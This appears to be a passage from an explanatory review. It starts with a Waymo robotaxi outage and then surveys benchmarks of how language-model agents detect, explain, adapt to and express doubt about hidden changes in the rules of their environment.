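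The explanation that a backlog of requests held up the cars is plausible, but Waymo is the only source for it. At the hearing, the company would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Roy (2025) reported in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that Koopman and another expert, Cummings, want operators whose fleets pass a certain size to meet extra permit requirements showing that they can cope with large-scale failures.

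Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, which should let its staff react sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that one decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. But the cars there will then cross more junctions without human confirmation, including some where police officers are directing traffic by hand.

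## Language-model agents when hidden rules change

When a robot asks for help, the person who answers usually has to work out what is wrong. An agent built on a language model could explain the problem in words. Such an agent is a program that calls the model at each step. The model receives a text containing the goal, the current observation and a record of earlier events, and it outputs the next action, such as a command to a booking system or a move in a game.

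The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent can adapt only through this text and any notes the program keeps. In this it resembles the robot policies that infer the current physics from recent history. But a language model can also reason about feedback, design an experiment to decide between two explanations, and report a confidence level.

### Four abilities

Suppose a language model controls the robot in the running example and b changes from 1 to 1.8. A good response could draw on four abilities:

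- *Noticing the change*: the robot no longer moves as it did.
- *Saying what changed*: each correction now has 1.8 times its old effect, and the floor has not become rougher.
- *Acting well afterwards*: the agent switches to a = −s/1.8.
- *Stating calibrated doubt*: the agent gives a calibrated probability that b has changed.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. The randomised policy a = −0.6s performs well at b = 1.8 but does not detect the change. A language model might detect that the deviations have grown, wrongly attribute them to wind, and continue to overcorrect. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence of the other three abilities.

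### Decisions under a rule that changes midway

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a series of routine decisions governed by a hidden rule. In one of the 256 episodes, the agent schedules work in a factory. For each work order, it chooses one of four actions, from leaving the sequence alone to moving the work order to other equipment. Eight numbers describe each work order, but only three affect which action is best. Other episodes concern finance, healthcare and cybersecurity.

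The agent knows that the rule belongs to one of four families. The rule may add up the relevant numbers, use only the weakest condition, use only the strongest, or check the numbers in order of priority. The agent has to find out which family applies, which numbers matter, and whether a higher value calls for stronger or weaker action.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see, without penalty, what all four actions would earn in each. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes in two ways: one of the three numbers is replaced by another, and a second reverses its effect. For example, in the factory, falling output on the production line called for stronger action before the change, but rising output did afterwards.

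The agent learns from its instructions that the rule may change and that a sudden drop in payoffs may be a sign of this, but not whether or when the change will happen. It therefore knows what kind of event to look for, unlike a robot that steps onto clear ice.

Wang and colleagues score the decisions by *calibrated accuracy*, which has nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities. For one work order, the four actions earned 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. Rescaled so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1, they are worth 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0, and a random choice is worth 0.40 on average. If p is the agent's average rescaled payoff over all cases and q is the average for random choice, calibrated accuracy is

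(p − q) / (1 − q)

This score is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice. If the work order above were the only case, choosing the first action would score (0.57 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 28%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent could say what had changed by asking it, just before the change and again at the end, which numbers mattered and in which direction. They compared the differences between its two answers with the three actual changes (one number dropped, one added and one direction reversed) and computed an F1 score. An agent that correctly reports the dropped and added numbers, misses the reversal and reports no false changes scores 0.8.

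| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Identifying the change (F1) | Same account before and after | Test cases per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 12.1% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 21.9% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 29.4% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 54.2% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 65.6% | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 13 |
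| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 29.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 33.3% | 5 |

The two weakest models scored close to random choice even before the change, so their scores had little room to fall. The other six lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change. They recovered only partly and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the agent gave the same account of the rule before and after the change. This doesn't measure how often agents missed the change, because an agent may see its payoffs fall without finding a better explanation, or may alter its account for no good reason. Llama 3.1 8B gave a different account in two-thirds of episodes, but its revisions were seldom correct. An agent also can't report that a number has stopped mattering if it never knew the number mattered. Even Gemini 3.8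 Flash named exactly the right three numbers in only 44% of episodes before the change.

Reversals were harder to identify than replacements. Across all models, the agents recovered 33.5% of the dropped and added numbers but only 10.8% of the reversed directions. The comparison is a little unfair because a reversal counts only if the agent had the direction right both times.

GPT-6 Sol's run in the factory shows that an agent can miss a reversal even when it has seen the evidence. After the change, Sol tried two work orders that differed only in the trend of the line's output, which was −1 in one and 1 in the other. With the higher trend, the payoff for a mild intervention fell from 0.67 to 0.51 and the payoff for a stronger one rose from −0.08 to 0.12, so rising output now called for stronger action. But Sol chose the strongest action for an order on a line with sharply falling output, and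 received the lowest payoff of the four. At the end of the episode, it reported the new number correctly but still gave the old direction.

### Better experiments, not more of them

Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions to find out what had limited the agents' performance. Removing the rule change raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average. Supplying more evidence, by keeping past cases and choices in the agent's text, raised it by 9.4 points. Normally, the program deletes each batch after the agent makes its decisions and leaves only the payoffs.

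These averages cover six models. Including Qwen3.5-9B, which took the same tests, the average gains are 5.3 and 10.3 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not take part. The effect of the rule change differed greatly between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points without the rule change, while GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. Sol examined 99 test cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it did not, so it may have made up for the change by experimenting more.

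Extra evidence did not help every model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.9 points lower when it was shown the old cases. It ran 17 experiments per episode instead of 42 and almost never retested an old case, so it may have relied on cases that were misleading under the new rule.

Requiring every agent to experiment before each batch raised the average number of test cases the seven models examined per episode from 43 to 63, but their scores fell by 1.4 points, a statistically insignificant change. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents probably choose uninformative experiments, although they did not directly measure the experiments' quality.

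Repeating an old experiment is especially useful for noticing a change. Payoffs in this benchmark contain no noise, so a single repeated test with a different result proves that the rule has changed. A robot with noisy movements would need to combine evidence from several steps. Among the five models that had some success at repeating tests and identifying changes, identification tended to be better in episodes with more repeated tests, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.66. GPT-6 Luna, which gave an unchanged account most often, repeated fewer than one test per episode.

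### Keeping rules that evidence can overturn

An agent's designer can also store the rules outside the language model and let a separate program decide when to trust them. A different team, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built such a system. It works as follows:

1. The language model predicts the result of an action. If the prediction fails, or a decision turns on something unknown, the program forms a hypothesis of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows".
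2. Later observations or deliberate experiments test the hypothesis. The program fixes what would count for or against it beforehand.
3. The hypothesis becomes a rule only after it has held in at least two episodes and with at least two sets of objects.
4. Only rules may change the agent's predictions and plans.
5. Counterexamples narrow a rule to the cases where it still holds. If they leave it without support, the program retires it.

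In the main test of changing rules, a character controlled by Claude Haiku 4.5 had 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matched the door but never worked. The blue one opened the door in episodes 1 to 20 and the green one in episodes 21 to 40, with no announcement of the switch. Two versions of the task added a second surprise. In one, the character could lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the other, the key only unlocked the door, and the character had to open it in a separate step with empty hands.

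The comparison included a frozen world model, which uses the same language model's predictions without any learned rules, and WorldEvolver, which collects past transitions and facts as it goes. These are the success rates before and after the switch, from 60 episodes each:

| System | Key switch only | Box needs a shut door | Door opens in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world model | 48% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
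| WorldEvolver | 20% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 17% |
| EvoBelief | 83% → 78% | 62% → 95% | 78% → 82% |

The frozen model's failures in the last two columns come from the second surprise, since it also did badly before the switch. In the first column, it solved about half the episodes both before and after the switch. The switch did not hurt its performance because it had never learned that the blue key worked. The table is therefore better evidence that learning rules helps than that revising them does. A fairer control would be a system that learned the blue-key rule and then stopped learning.

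The history of a single rule shows more about revision. In one run, a rule about the blue key guided every plan up to episode 20. It failed at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. After these failures in two separate episodes, the program set aside the evidence from before the switch. The character succeeded again in episode 24 by experimenting, and the program validated a rule for the green key in episode 26. Averages over 20 episodes do not show this temporary drop in success. They can even rise after the switch, because the early episodes include the time EvoBelief spends learning its first rules.

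Without active experiments, success in the two harder versions fell from 79% to under 1%, because the important rules never gained enough support. In another set of runs, the program learned the rules but never used them to act. Success fell only from 70% to 57%, because the experiments themselves often got the character through the door.

Removing the requirement for independent confirmation made almost no difference: the success rate was 68% without it and 70% with it. Wang and colleagues point out that the results of actions in this game aren't random, and that random environments would need statistical tests instead of simple counts. If an action failed by chance one time in twenty, two failures would occur within 40 uses on average, even if nothing had changed. A program that discarded a rule after two failures would keep discarding good rules, while one that waited for more failures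 would respond later to a real change, as with any alarm threshold.

### Strange physics and no instruction to look for it

An agent with a task can notice a change because it starts to fail. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models no task or hints, telling them only to explore a simulated room and report what they learned. The agents could push, throw and hold balls and boxes, and design instruments such as a pendulum.

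The framework, called LongChang, has one room with ordinary physics and 14 rooms with one altered law each. In one altered room, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, balls swap colours when they touch. The laws do not change during a run, so the shift is between training and deployment. What the models learned about ordinary physics in training no longer fully holds in the altered rooms.

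A report counted as a discovery if it identified the altered law and the recorded experiments supported all its claims. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other eleven models made none.

That contrast depends partly on the second condition. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Of Astra's reports, 97.6% passed, although only 19.0% had the law right. A single claim that goes beyond the evidence fails a report, so the check may penalise models that make many claims. The judge was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same company as Astra, and no human checked its verdicts.

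Some agents saw an anomaly and did not follow it up. In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object stops the force for ten seconds. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both saw the red ball start to move again after a pause, which could have revealed the law. Gemini carried on with its plan, but Astra postponed its planned test, measured the delay, and found that pushing the blue ball also restarted the pause.

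Telling Astra that the physics might be altered, and giving it a clue about the room, raised its discovery rate only to 28.6%, so failure to look was not the main obstacle. Astra often found part of a law, for instance that two red balls attracted each other, without working out how the attraction depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because Astra stopped after about 40 either way. When Astra could not build instruments, its discovery rate fell to 4.8%.

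The room with ordinary physics tests for false alarms. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1%), either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. In one case, a DeepSeek model found that a ball rolled further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so different starting speeds could explain the different distances. A robot that acted on such a conclusion might replace a controller that was working well.

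### Many disturbances at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tested only whether agents could keep acting well. It used a grid game in which the agent collects three keys and leaves through a door. The agent sees only a five-by-five window of cells, and some of what it sees is wrong. Every 25 steps the hidden "weather" can change, which affects how reliably moves work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the game can move the agent elsewhere, and at step 100 the agent's moves can become less reliable.

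Five models each played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The highest success rates were 50% on the 6 × 6 grid (Gemini 3 Pro), 42% on 8 × 8 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 38% on 10 × 10 (Gemini 3 Pro). With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

The results are weaker evidence about adaptation than the list of disturbances suggests. The instructions warn that the world may change, and the log of recent events can include a message that the environment has shifted, so the agent need not detect the change itself. Many games also ended before much had changed. Apart from Qwen3, which won only one game in total, the models' winning games on the smallest grid lasted between 23 and 43 steps on average, long enough for at most one change of weather. Even on the largest grid the averages were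 below 100 steps, so a typical win came before the agent's own moves became less reliable.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied some disturbances one at a time, with the others switched off, but not the weather. Each result comes from five games, so an agent that wins three could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Their finding that being moved every ten steps helped GPT-5.2 is therefore very uncertain.

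The table shows which of the four abilities each study measures:

| Study | Noticing a change | Saying what changed | Acting well afterwards | Calibrated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaExploreBench | Indirectly, from the agent's accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| EvoBelief | Indirectly, from retired rules | Rules are readable, but the success rate does not score them | Yes | No |
| LongChang | Departures from ordinary physics only | Yes, in the final report | No | Partly, by checking claims against evidence |
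| Grid game | No | No | Yes | No |

### Doubt in words, and the option to abstain

None of these studies had agents report the probability that the rules had changed. AdaExploreBench lets agents abstain on individual cases, but they have no reason to, because abstaining earns 0 and counts as a wrong answer. The four payoffs in each case add up to zero, so at least one action always has an expected payoff of zero or more, whatever the agent believes. An agent with no idea which action is best therefore loses nothing on average by guessing.

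*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), is the best-known test of abstention in language models. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. The 20 models tested often answered when they should have declined, and extra training in reasoning made them worse at abstaining. Some questions concern outdated information, which is a little like a changed rule, but the model answers each question separately and does not act in a changing environment. The CoinRun experiments tested abstention in an agent, but the agent was not a language model, and the rules of its environment did not change either.

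A test of calibrated doubt would need some episodes where the rule changes and some where it doesn't. In AdaExploreBench's main setting the rule changes in every episode, so an agent that always announced a change by the end would always be right. LongChang's ordinary room shows why episodes without a change are necessary.

An agent can use a simple calculation to estimate whether a hidden rule has changed. Suppose it normally picks the best action in 75% of cases, but in only 45% just after a change. The probability that it gets three or fewer right in a batch of eight is about 2.7% if the rule is unchanged and about 48% if it has just changed. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the rule had just changed, a batch that bad raises the chance to about 66%. A calibrated agent would report roughly that figure, then repeat an informative old test to check whether the rule had changed.

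A robot can seldom settle the question so easily, because its experiments take time, can cause a fall and give noisy results. AdaExploreBench also lacks the feedback of a control loop, since a bad decision does not affect the next work order. Even in LongChang, which simulates moving objects, the agent gives one command at a time and can think before the next. The robot in the running example has to respond within a few steps at b = 2.2. A fast detector and a fallback controller are better suited to that job than a language model, which might help afterwards by choosing a safe test and explaining to the operator what has probably changed.
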